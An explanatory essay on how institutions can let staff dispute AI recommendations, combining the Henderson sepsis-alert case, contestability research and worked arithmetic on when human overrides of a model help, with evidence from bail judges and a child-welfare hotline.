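# Designing procedures for disputing an AI system's recommendation inside an institution

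## What a dispute procedure is and what it has to do

Hospitals, welfare offices, courts, banks and online platforms give their staff recommendations from AI systems. A recommendation can be a score, a flag, a diagnosis or a proposed action, as long as the institution expects a person to act on it or reject it. A dispute procedure is the institution's arrangement, written or customary, for when that person thinks the recommendation is wrong. It determines who may object and to whom, what the objector has to show, who settles the matter, and what is recorded afterwards.

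Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, disputed a treatment prompted by an AI alert a few years ago. An elderly woman had arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system issued an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse told Hart to room her, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear that much fluid and her lungs might fill with it. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

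This account comes from Hart, who believes the fluids could have led to a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not discuss the case. If he was right, the outcome depended on a doctor being within earshot, which is not an adequate dispute procedure.

The AI may also have been right, since nothing in the story shows that the woman did not have sepsis. By Hart's account, the mistake was in the protocol, written by people, that went from "possible sepsis" to "give fluids". What staff call the AI's recommendation is often a prediction combined with a rule like this one, and somebody has to work out which part failed.

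### Override, dispute, appeal, second opinion

A staff member overrides a recommendation by acting against it on their own authority. If the hospital had let Hart withhold the fluids and write down why, that would have been an override. A dispute is a disagreement that the staff member records or passes to someone else to settle. The charge nurse did not accept that the choice was Hart's to make, so someone above them both had to settle his objection, and it reached such a person by luck.

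In an appeal, the person affected by a decision asks the institution to reconsider it. A second opinion is a fresh judgement of the same case by another qualified person or system, and it does not require a disagreement. For example, some breast-screening programmes have two readers look at every image. In arbitration, a third reader or a panel settles a disagreement between the two.

The doctor in Henderson both gave a second opinion and settled the dispute. But a supervisor can settle a dispute without giving a second opinion, by checking that the paperwork is in order and forming no view of the case.

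Behind all of these stands the default, the outcome that takes effect if nobody does anything further. In Henderson the default was fluids.

### How staff differ from the people a decision affects

Staff usually know things that the model does not. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health policy at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Staff also see many cases. A benefits officer who handles forty fraud flags a month may notice that they cluster on people with irregular working hours, whereas a claimant sees only her own flag, if the office tells her about it. But she knows her own circumstances better than anyone in the office does.

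Claimants and staff also have different motives. A claimant has every reason to appeal a refusal, whether or not it was sound, and very little reason to report an overpayment. Staff have no such stake in the outcome and can in principle catch errors in both directions, though they also want to save time, meet targets and stay out of trouble. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 real cases in which people challenged AI systems. Individuals mostly reacted to a loss, while professional associations, unions and employee groups often acted before any immediate harm, to defend working standards or ethics. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, which are unlikely to include an officer's quiet disagreement with a recommendation.

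The two groups may also want different things from a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls contestation "a credible second look" and draws on Tom Tyler's account of procedural justice. In that account, people accept decisions when they experience voice, neutrality, respect and an intelligible explanation, so an appeal can do some good even when the decision stands. A staff dispute does less good when it fails, because hearing a nurse courteously does not help the patient if the hospital gives the fluids anyway.

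Staff often have the power to stop a decision before it takes effect, whereas an appeal normally comes afterwards. But staff answer to the employer that bought the system. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United. Twenty-four percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 percent could not override it at all. These are nurses' own reports to a union, and some nurses may have been wrong about the patient. By their accounts, though, some can override the system themselves, some have to win a dispute first, and some can do neither.

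### The chain from error to correction

For an institution to correct an error, five things have to happen.

1. Noticing: someone sees that the recommendation is wrong.
2. Raising: that person tells someone who can act on it.
3. Examination: a reviewer looks at the case itself.
4. Change: the decision comes out differently.
5. Repair: the institution corrects the model, the data or the rule that produced the error.

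Some errors escape correction at each step. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, makes people less likely to notice errors. Hart noticed a problem and raised it, but got no further because the charge nurse answered him by pointing back to the alert. Institutions can also block an objection on purpose. Pi and colleagues sorted the responses in their cases into six strategies, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting contestation and making a tactical concession.

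Losses compound from step to step. If four in five of the errors that reach each step go on to the next, about 41 of 100 wrong recommendations end in a changed decision and about 33 in a repair. A perfect reviewer would raise those figures only to 51 and 41, because the other errors would still be lost at other steps, many of them before they reached the reviewer.

Repair is the easiest step to forget, because by then the patient is safe. Scientific American mentions no change to the alert or the protocol after Hart's refusal. If the hospital changed nothing, the next dialysis patient with low blood pressure would have triggered the same order. The AI Incident Database's *Nurses* page, part of a public collection of AI failures, lists the episode under a date in February 2026, years after it happened.

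Research models of contestation tend to cover the middle of this chain. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises one by Lyons and colleagues in which the system decides, then the person receives notice of the decision and of the chance to contest it, an explanation, and a way to start a challenge, which sets off a review. That sequence suits someone who would otherwise not know about the decision. A nurse with the alert on her screen already knows about it, but she needs the review to produce a result.

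### Two ways to fail

A dispute procedure can fail by letting a wrong recommendation stand or by overruling a right one. Discussion of human oversight focuses on the first failure, which Hart's story illustrates, but the second can also kill people. For example, a nurse might win a dispute by persuading a doctor not to treat a patient who really has sepsis.

Two terms from medical testing, sensitivity and specificity, can describe how well a dispute procedure works. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Likewise, a dispute procedure's sensitivity is the share of wrong recommendations it overturns, and its specificity is the share of right recommendations it leaves alone. These are separate from the model's own sensitivity and specificity in detecting, for example, sepsis or fraud. A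 hospital that ignores every objection has perfect specificity and no sensitivity. One that accepts every objection overturns all the wrong recommendations its staff notice, but also any right ones they mistakenly dispute.

Institutions seldom know either figure. They can more easily measure the override rate, which is the share of all recommendations that staff act against, and the reversal rate, which is the share of disputed or appealed decisions that change on review. Both rates measure disagreement, which is evidence of error but not proof. To measure sensitivity or specificity, someone has to know the right answer independently. One way is to add seeded cases, whose correct answers the institution already knows, to the normal workload and see what happens to them.

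### What contestability research offers

A system or process is contestable if people can challenge its outputs and have them changed. Most of the sizeable literature on contestability concerns the people whom decisions affect. Staff appear in it mainly as the people who hear the challenges.

European law also focuses on the claimant. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Its third paragraph gives the individual at least the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". It gives no such right to an officer who disagrees with a score.

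The paragraph also leaves open how contesting should work. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, set out four archetypes for such a right, along two axes. A contestation rule fixes the details in advance, such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, whereas a contestation standard announces the right and leaves the details to later decision-makers. Then, a procedural right gives a person a process and nothing more, while a substantive one also names the grounds on which a challenge can rest. Kaminski and Urban had affected individuals in mind. Carried over to a welfare office's own staff, the four might look like this:

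| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | An officer may file an objection within five days; a senior officer replies within ten. | The same deadlines, and the senior officer must withdraw a flag that rests on wrong data. |
| **Standard** | Officers may challenge a flag. | Officers may challenge a flag that rests on wrong data. |

A manager who tells staff they can always come and talk has set up the kind of arrangement in the bottom-left box. It requires no resources and doesn't oblige anyone to answer.

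Design researchers have approached the matter from the system's side. The most systematic attempt, according to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, is a framework by Alfrink and colleagues, with five features that a contestable system should have and six practices for the organisation that builds and runs it. The features are:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, for instance a second system whose disagreement sends the case to a person;
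- interactive control, so that users can correct or override an output;
- explanations of how the system behaves;
- a way to request human review and intervention;
- tools with which affected people or third parties can scrutinise the system as a whole.

The practices start before deployment, with safeguards such as impact assessments and with what the framework calls agonistic development, in which affected groups argue over how the model represents them. Quality assurance takes place during development and continues after deployment, when corrections and appeals should feed back into the system. The remaining practices are risk mitigation, such as training users in the system's limits, and third-party oversight.

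Alfrink and colleagues built the framework from a small sample of academic papers and left testing for later, so it works better as a checklist than as evidence of what succeeds. Interactive control is mainly for staff, and review requests are for affected people and those acting for them, so neither covers an officer who disagrees with a recommendation but may not override it.

### Attempts at a formal definition

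Recent papers have tried to define exactly when a decision is contestable. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) starts from a fact the decision-maker wants to know but cannot observe. Let y = 1 if a loan applicant would repay and y = 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is to lend if y = 1 and refuse if y = 0. Because the bank cannot observe y, it relies on the applicant's features x. The epistemically correct decision is to lend if the true probability of repayment given those features, p(x), exceeds a threshold τ. This is the best decision available on those features at the risk the bank has chosen to accept. The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate of p and x̃ denotes the features on file.

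A decision is epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision warranted by p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features, and normatively contestable if it differs from y, the actual outcome. Suppose a bank requires a repayment probability of at least 0.8. A clerk mistypes an applicant's income, so the model returns 0.72 instead of the correct estimate of 0.86, and the bank refuses the loan. That refusal is epistemically contestable. Another applicant's true probability is 0.72 and the bank refuses her, but she would have repaid. This refusal is only normatively contestable, and no reviewer could have known from the features in the file that she would repay. A dispute procedure will therefore appear much less sensitive if "wrong" means wrong in hindsight.

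Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that should move a decision-maker by its own standards:

- predictive multiplicity, where equally well-supported models disagree about the person;
- incorrect feature values;
- neglected overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would reverse the decision.

They argue that the usual machine explanations fall short of this. Such explanations can show that the system gets some similar cases wrong without showing that it got this one wrong. Frontline staff can rarely train a rival model, but they come across wrong entries and missing facts all day. Hart's catheter counts as a missing fact, at least as evidence against the fluids.

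*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The paper separates the evidence needed to trigger a review from the stronger evidence needed to overturn the decision. It adopts the lower standard, which requires only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error. If a nurse must meet the higher standard before anyone will look at the patient, even good reviewers will never see some of the errors. But Huang and Grote assume full automation. Staff disputes arise when a human has the final say, and the paper sets those cases aside because the challenger would have to understand both the model and what the human did with it.

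*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed something broader that included scoring. On access to contestation, a system gets 0 if nobody can challenge it, 1 if only experts can and 2 if stakeholders broadly can, so a tool that only hospital clinicians can challenge gets 1. The paper's formal measure is a weighted sum of three terms: whether explanations give people something to act on, whether challenges can change a decision or the system, and the success rate of challenges for whichever stakeholder fares worst. The last term protects weak groups, but an institution could maximize it by granting every challenge, including mistaken ones, and the measure has no counterpart to specificity to penalize this.

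### Professionals and their own tools

Even research on public agencies can leave out the caseworker. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 experts in AI regulation about a French system that predicts welfare fraud and covers 13 million households. The experts advised a beneficiary whom the system had flagged, and then the agency. The study did not ask them to advise a caseworker who opens the file and thinks the flag is mistaken.

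Mulligan and Kluttz (2019), in *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work*, interviewed lawyers and vendors about predictive coding, software that sorts the documents in a lawsuit into those to hand to the other side and those to withhold. They concluded that lawyers should not be "relatively passive recipients of system wisdom" who must go outside the system to challenge it. Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan develop this point in *Shaping Our Tools*. They argue that policies centred on explanation treat questioning as something that happens outside the tool, in appeals and exception handling, whereas a contestable tool encourages users to question it during use and learns from their questions.

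Their model is a system that Hirsch and colleagues designed for psychotherapy, which came with three principles: deploy in phases with expert users who give feedback, let users trace a prediction back to what produced it, and let them record disagreement. Hirsch and colleagues also worried that managers might use the tool to assess therapists crudely, which would give therapists a good reason not to record their disagreements.

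Kluttz and colleagues call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques", and they report that the evidence on whether explanations improve decisions is inconclusive. Their approach also fits lawyers better than it fits Hart, because a lawyer who distrusts the software's sorting can usually re-sort the documents herself. Even with an excellent explanation of the sepsis score and a button for recording his disagreement, Hart would still have needed somebody with the authority to cancel the fluids.

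## The arithmetic of disagreement between staff and a model

If an institution gives someone the authority Hart lacked, that person will sometimes overrule the model when it was right. Whether the authority still benefits the institution overall depends on how often staff are right when they disagree with the model. We can calculate whether it does under a few simplifying assumptions.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has sepsis. The model answers correctly with probability a, and the staff member with probability h. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the staff member gets wrong than on any others. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. The model alone is wrong with probability (1−a)h, and the person alone with probability a(1−h). The chance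 that the model is wrong, given a disagreement, is therefore

(1−a)h / [(1−a)h + a(1−h)].

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, a model that is right in 95 percent of them and staff who are right in 90 percent.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 8,550 | 950 |
| **Model wrong** | 450 | 50 |

The model is wrong in 450 of the 1,400 disagreements, or 32 percent, and the person is wrong in the other 950. So staff who are right nine times out of ten overall are wrong in about two out of three disagreements with this model. This is because the model errs so rarely that staff errors make up most of the disagreements, not because disagreeing makes their judgement worse. Real overrides may do better or worse than this, because staff choose which disagreements to act on. In another 50 cases both are wrong, but nobody raises a dispute because they agree.

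### What a reviewer adds and what silence costs

Following the model in every disagreement leaves 500 errors, and following the person leaves 1,000. If a reviewer settles every disagreement and is right in 80 percent of them, the reviewer gets 280 wrong. Adding the 50 shared errors gives 330, about a third fewer than always following the model.

A less accurate reviewer could do harm. The model is right in 950 of the 1,400 disagreements, so a reviewer has to be right in more than about 68 percent of them to improve on always siding with the model. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove more generally that sending a set of cases to review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model is. They tested this on a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The predicted break-even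 accuracy was 93 percent, and when they varied the reviewer's accuracy, review began to help somewhere between 90 and 95 percent.

The figures so far assume that staff raise every disagreement. If they raise only 40 percent and the model's answer stands in the rest, the reviewer sees 560 cases and gets 112 wrong. The model is wrong in 270 of the 840 unraised cases. With the 50 errors that staff and the model share, the total is 432. The reviewer now removes 68 errors, down from 170 when staff raised every disagreement. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 320 errors, only 10 fewer than the 330 that the fallible reviewer left when staff raised them all.

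That calculation assumes staff choose at random which doubts to raise. If they keep quiet mainly about weak doubts, their silence does less harm and can even help. Suppose the 560 cases they raise include 350 of the model's 450 correctable errors. The same reviewer then leaves 262 errors, because the reviewer sees fewer correct recommendations and so overturns fewer by mistake. If staff instead keep quiet about the doubts most likely to annoy a supervisor, there is no reason to expect this benefit.

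### When the model improves

If the model's accuracy rises to 99 percent and the staff's stays at 90, they disagree in 1,080 cases, and the model is wrong in 90 of those, about 8 percent. To be useful, a reviewer must be right in about 92 percent of the disagreements.

| Errors left in 10,000 cases | Model right in 95% | Model right in 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Model always wins | 500 | 100 |
| Staff always win | 1,000 | 1,000 |
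| Reviewer right in 80% of disagreements | 330 | 226 |
| The same reviewer, but staff raise only 40% | 432 | 150 |
| Reviewer right in 95% of disagreements | 120 | 64 |

After the model upgrade, the reviewer who used to remove a third of the errors more than doubles them, though the damage is smaller when staff keep their disagreements to themselves. An institution that upgrades its model without changing its dispute procedure could miss this, because the reviewer is as good as last year.

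Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, sets out a result in voting theory that dates back to the 1980s. The best way to combine independent yes-or-no judgements is to weight each by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly that judgement favours one answer over the other. For judges who are equally good at recognising both answers, this amounts to multiplying their odds of being right when they agree. A nurse who is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so two such nurses who agree have odds of 81 to 1. Together they outweigh a model that is right 95 percent of the time (19 to 1), but not one that is right 99 percent of the time (99 to 1). A second opinion from an equally good colleague is therefore no longer enough to outweigh the model once its accuracy passes about 98.8 percent. A third nurse who agreed would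 raise the odds to 729 to 1, enough to outweigh the 99 percent model.

Disputes still matter by then, because 90 errors remain correctable, and 90 missed cases of sepsis are a lot. But the reviewer has to be very good or have information the model does not.

Staff may also check less carefully as errors become rare, so h need not stay at 90. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI becomes more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a formal version. If the AI errs with probability p and a checker catches a share q of its errors, the output is right with probability 1 − p(1−q). A checker who catches half the errors raises accuracy from 95 to 97.5 percent with the weaker model, but only from 99 to 99.5 percent with the stronger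 one. Someone paid by observed accuracy therefore gains less from checking as the AI improves, and the paper proves that the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency whose screening error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives. As a result, harmful approvals rise by half.

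### When both make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption here. A nurse and a model that rely on the same mistaken lab value will tend to both be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives the algebra. Let a be the model's accuracy, h the person's accuracy, and C the chance that both are wrong minus (1−a)(1−h), which is what that chance would be if their errors were independent. Then the model alone is wrong with probability (1−a)h − C, and the person alone with probability a(1−h) − C. Every additional shared error removes one case from each kind of disagreement. Fewer of the model's errors then reach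 the dispute procedure, and if the model is more accurate than the person, they also make up a smaller share of the disputes.

They also measured the overlap, using 416 online raters and 3,957 questions on matters such as deception and unsafe plans by AI agents, and found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors. At that correlation, shared errors in the 95 percent example rise from 50 to about 318. Disagreements fall to 864, and the model is wrong in only 21 percent of them. The reviewer who is right in 80 percent of disagreements now leaves 491 errors, nine fewer than if the model always won. Groups of three raters were right on only 62.5 percent of these questions, so the correlation for nurses or benefits officers could be quite different, but even a moderate correlation would cancel nearly all of a decent reviewer's benefit.

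Showing people the recommendation first may make their errors overlap more with the model's. In one condition of a study by Shi and colleagues, raters saw three candidate answers from the model with short rationales. On questions the model got wrong, the groups' accuracy was 21 percent, compared with 37 percent without help. On questions it got right, their accuracy was 7 points higher than without help. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned raters at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

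The hospital may not know *a* very precisely either. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no answers and ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI whose quality is uncertain. If the person's errors and the AI's are negatively correlated, cautiously combining their estimates is guaranteed to help, provided the AI is at least somewhat informative. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human. GPT-5's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with human errors on one set of forecasts and 0.22 on another. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these to 0.50 and −0.34, but none of the other prompts they tried produced a negative correlation.

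### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors gives a missed case of sepsis the same weight as an unnecessary treatment. If half the patients are sick, and the nurse thinks a patient has sepsis while the model does not, the odds that she is right in the 95 percent example are 450 to 950. Treating is then the better choice, even with no reviewer, if a miss is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm. With the 99 percent model, a miss would have to be 11 times as bad. If the model raises the alarm and the nurse objects, the greater harm of a miss counts against her objection.

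It can therefore make sense to let objections in one direction succeed easily and to require strong evidence for objections in the other. But the hospital has to work out which direction is the cautious one, because the treatment itself can be the danger, as it was in Henderson by Hart's account.

Yu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whether a prediction should be reviewed at all. Their illustrative salmon example assigns a penalty of 100 units to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of "safe" is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 percent, and a prediction of "too warm" when that chance exceeds 33 percent.

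The odds also depend on how common the condition is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient independently, it is 83 percent. If one flags the patient and the other looks and does not, the same figures give about 2 percent. Staff who dispute a model's all-clear on a rare disease will usually be wrong, but the hospital should still act on their objection if a miss does more than about 47 times as much harm as a false alarm.

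### Easy and hard cases

Overall accuracy can hide which kinds of cases the model and staff each handle better. Suppose the model is still right 95 percent of the time and staff 90 percent, but 8,000 of the 10,000 cases are routine and 2,000 are hard, such as patients with unusual histories. The model gets 80 of the routine cases and 420 of the hard ones wrong, while staff get 700 and 300 wrong. Within each group, the model's errors are independent of the staff's.

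The model is wrong in about 10 percent of disagreements on routine cases and 60 percent on hard ones. If the hospital uses no reviewer and lets staff decide the hard cases and the model decide the routine ones, 380 errors remain. If the reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time settles the hard disagreements instead of staff, 262 errors remain. Sending that reviewer every disagreement takes more than twice as many reviews and leaves 342 errors.

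*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) shows that the benefit of combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's depends on how much their accuracy varies between types of case. In two of its scenarios, the average loss (a measure of error) is 0.75 for the person alone and 0.5 for the algorithm alone, and the combination gives more weight to whichever is better at each type of case. When the differences between types are modest, the combined loss is 0.53, worse than the algorithm's. When they are larger, it falls to 0.45, better than either alone. Even then, the loss on one type of case is higher than it would have been with the person alone.

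The difficulty is recognising the hard cases beforehand. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations of rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly by how confident each was. A perfect chooser would have scored more than ten points above either source alone, but the best rules they tested averaged 0.3 points below the better source. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

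### Facts that only staff have

An objection is worth more if it rests on information unavailable to the model. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for human judgement that can distinguish cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. They find that such judgement can improve predictions on some identifiable cases even where the algorithm is more accurate on average. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether staff have anything to add.

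Of the 1,400 disagreements in the 95 percent example, suppose staff can name a relevant fact missing from the file in 300, and are right in 240 of those. The model is wrong in only 210 of the other 1,100. If the hospital follows staff when they can name such a fact and the model otherwise, 320 errors remain in total, slightly fewer than if a reviewer settled all 1,400 disagreements. These figures are invented, but a hospital could collect real ones by including the question "What do you know that is not in the record?" on a form.

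*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lends some support to giving a person the narrow job of catching a model's obvious errors. Its theorem holds that, without further structure, no rule for combining two predictors is reliable unless it simply follows one of them. The exception is when one of them is certain, as a person may be when the model makes an obvious error.

A better model does not necessarily remove this advantage. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If a stronger model draws more from the same pool of records, the overlap stays about the same, and the model still lacks whatever the records leave out. That changes if the hospital adds a sensor or starts recording catheters. Overlap can also lead people to count evidence twice, for example when a nurse worried by a high temperature takes the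 alert as confirmation although it rests on the same reading. Because of this double counting, a weak AI in their model can make people perform worse than they would alone. A sufficiently strong AI does better without people unless they learn to use it well.

### When reviewers are short of time

In the original example, the reviewer settles 1,400 disagreements and removes 170 errors, or about one error for every eight reviews. With the 99 percent accurate model, even a reviewer who is right 95 percent of the time removes only 36 errors in 1,080 reviews, or one for every thirty.

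Yu and colleagues show that an institution with time to review only some cases should take them in order of expected saving. The expected saving is the chance that the model is wrong times the cost of that error, minus the cost of reviewing, which includes the reviewer's own mistakes. Each further review then saves no more than the one before. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that some likely errors are not worth a reviewer's time because review cannot fix them. An officer may be sure that a fraud flag is wrong, but if nobody can obtain the missing payslips, reviewing the same file again won't help much.

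Delay also does harm. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models experts with limited capacity, so cases queue and the harm from referring one more depends on how many are already waiting. A benefits office can perhaps hold a payment decision for a week, but a nurse who disputes an order for fluids needs an answer within minutes. Even an excellent reviewer can be useless to her if routine disagreements are ahead of hers in the queue.

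## How often staff are right when they override

The examples so far used invented accuracy figures. Real ones are hard to obtain because an override often prevents anyone from learning how the other choice would have turned out. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way round this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. They report that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. The details below come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same main result as the version now in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

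### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled the 37,855 cases in the study. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores came from a simple points system based on factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The algorithm recommended detention only at the highest new-arrest score, which about 16 percent of defendants received. Of those defendants, 54 percent still went free before trial. Of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, 12 percent stayed in jail because the judge detained them or they did not pay the bail the judge set. The overall override rate was 18 percent.

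The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, so the study has an agreed standard that most workplaces lack. But judges may differ in how much risk they accept, and a lenient judge isn't necessarily a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85 percent of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate among the 85 percent with the lowest risk scores. The difference is ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm), where both terms are misconduct rates among released defendants. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases more of them, gets a ΔM of zero. A positive ΔM means the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

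The benchmark includes some people whom the judge jailed, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimate them by comparing judges, who each saw a similar mix of defendants because the court assigned cases more or less at random within a shift. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to the rate for that whole group. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, fit a line and read off its value at 100 percent release. This gives 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for those whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Repeating this at other score cutoffs gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

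Among the defendants the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9 percent, higher than if they had released everybody. Releasing everybody would still have led to more misconduct in total, because more people would have been out. Compared with the algorithm at the same release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, though that figure has a standard error of 14 points. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. Still, a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

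The 90 percent figure is a share of judges, not of overrides. A rough calculation from the paper's averages suggests that about 71 percent of the defendants released against the algorithm's advice avoided misconduct, so most of those overrides look right individually in hindsight. But most defendants of every kind avoid misconduct, and on the paper's central estimates the judges would have done no worse by choosing at random from the same high-scoring group. Their decisions to hold defendants the algorithm recommended releasing don't look good either. Among defendants released in line with the algorithm's advice, the misconduct rate was about 14 percent, almost the same as the estimated 13.8 percent for everyone it recommended releasing. This implies that the defendants the judges held were, on average, no riskier than those they released.

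### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. Years of experience and political affiliation made no detectable difference. Police work was the only background trait that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That group was fairly broad because it included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent.

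To find where the gap came from, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The predicted decisions show how the judges would have done if they had applied their usual habits to those inputs alone. These predicted decisions were about equally accurate for both groups, and slightly less accurate than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, while the weaker judges' were less accurate. The gap therefore seems to come from how the judges used private information, meaning anything available to them but not to the algorithm.

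The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither did much to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on the report, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges lowered their release rate by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

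The better judges were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or supervision when they released someone. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, part of what looks like better prediction may be the effect of the conditions, which an algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot set.

The 90 percent figure may not apply to hospitals or benefits offices. These judges usually decided from the written report, before a video hearing that typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn the kind of thing a nurse picks up at a bedside. On the other hand, they were being compared with a simple points system. When the researchers substituted a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 percent.

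### Call workers and the wrong scores

Evidence from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to staff. Call workers there decide whether reports of possible neglect or mistreatment need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault then made some database queries return zeros, so the calculation could omit parts of a family's history. The workers saw the wrong scores without knowing about the fault. Researchers could later compare the wrong scores with the correct ones.

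De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on their screens. Among calls displayed with a score between 11 and 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions, as more than half of the underscored calls they sent on led to county services, compared with 15 percent of the other calls they sent on.

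Scores that were too high caused more difficulty. A flag on the highest-scoring calls made investigation the default unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers sent 66 percent of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57 percent of those the fault had flagged by mistake, so they were somewhat better than chance at spotting a false flag.

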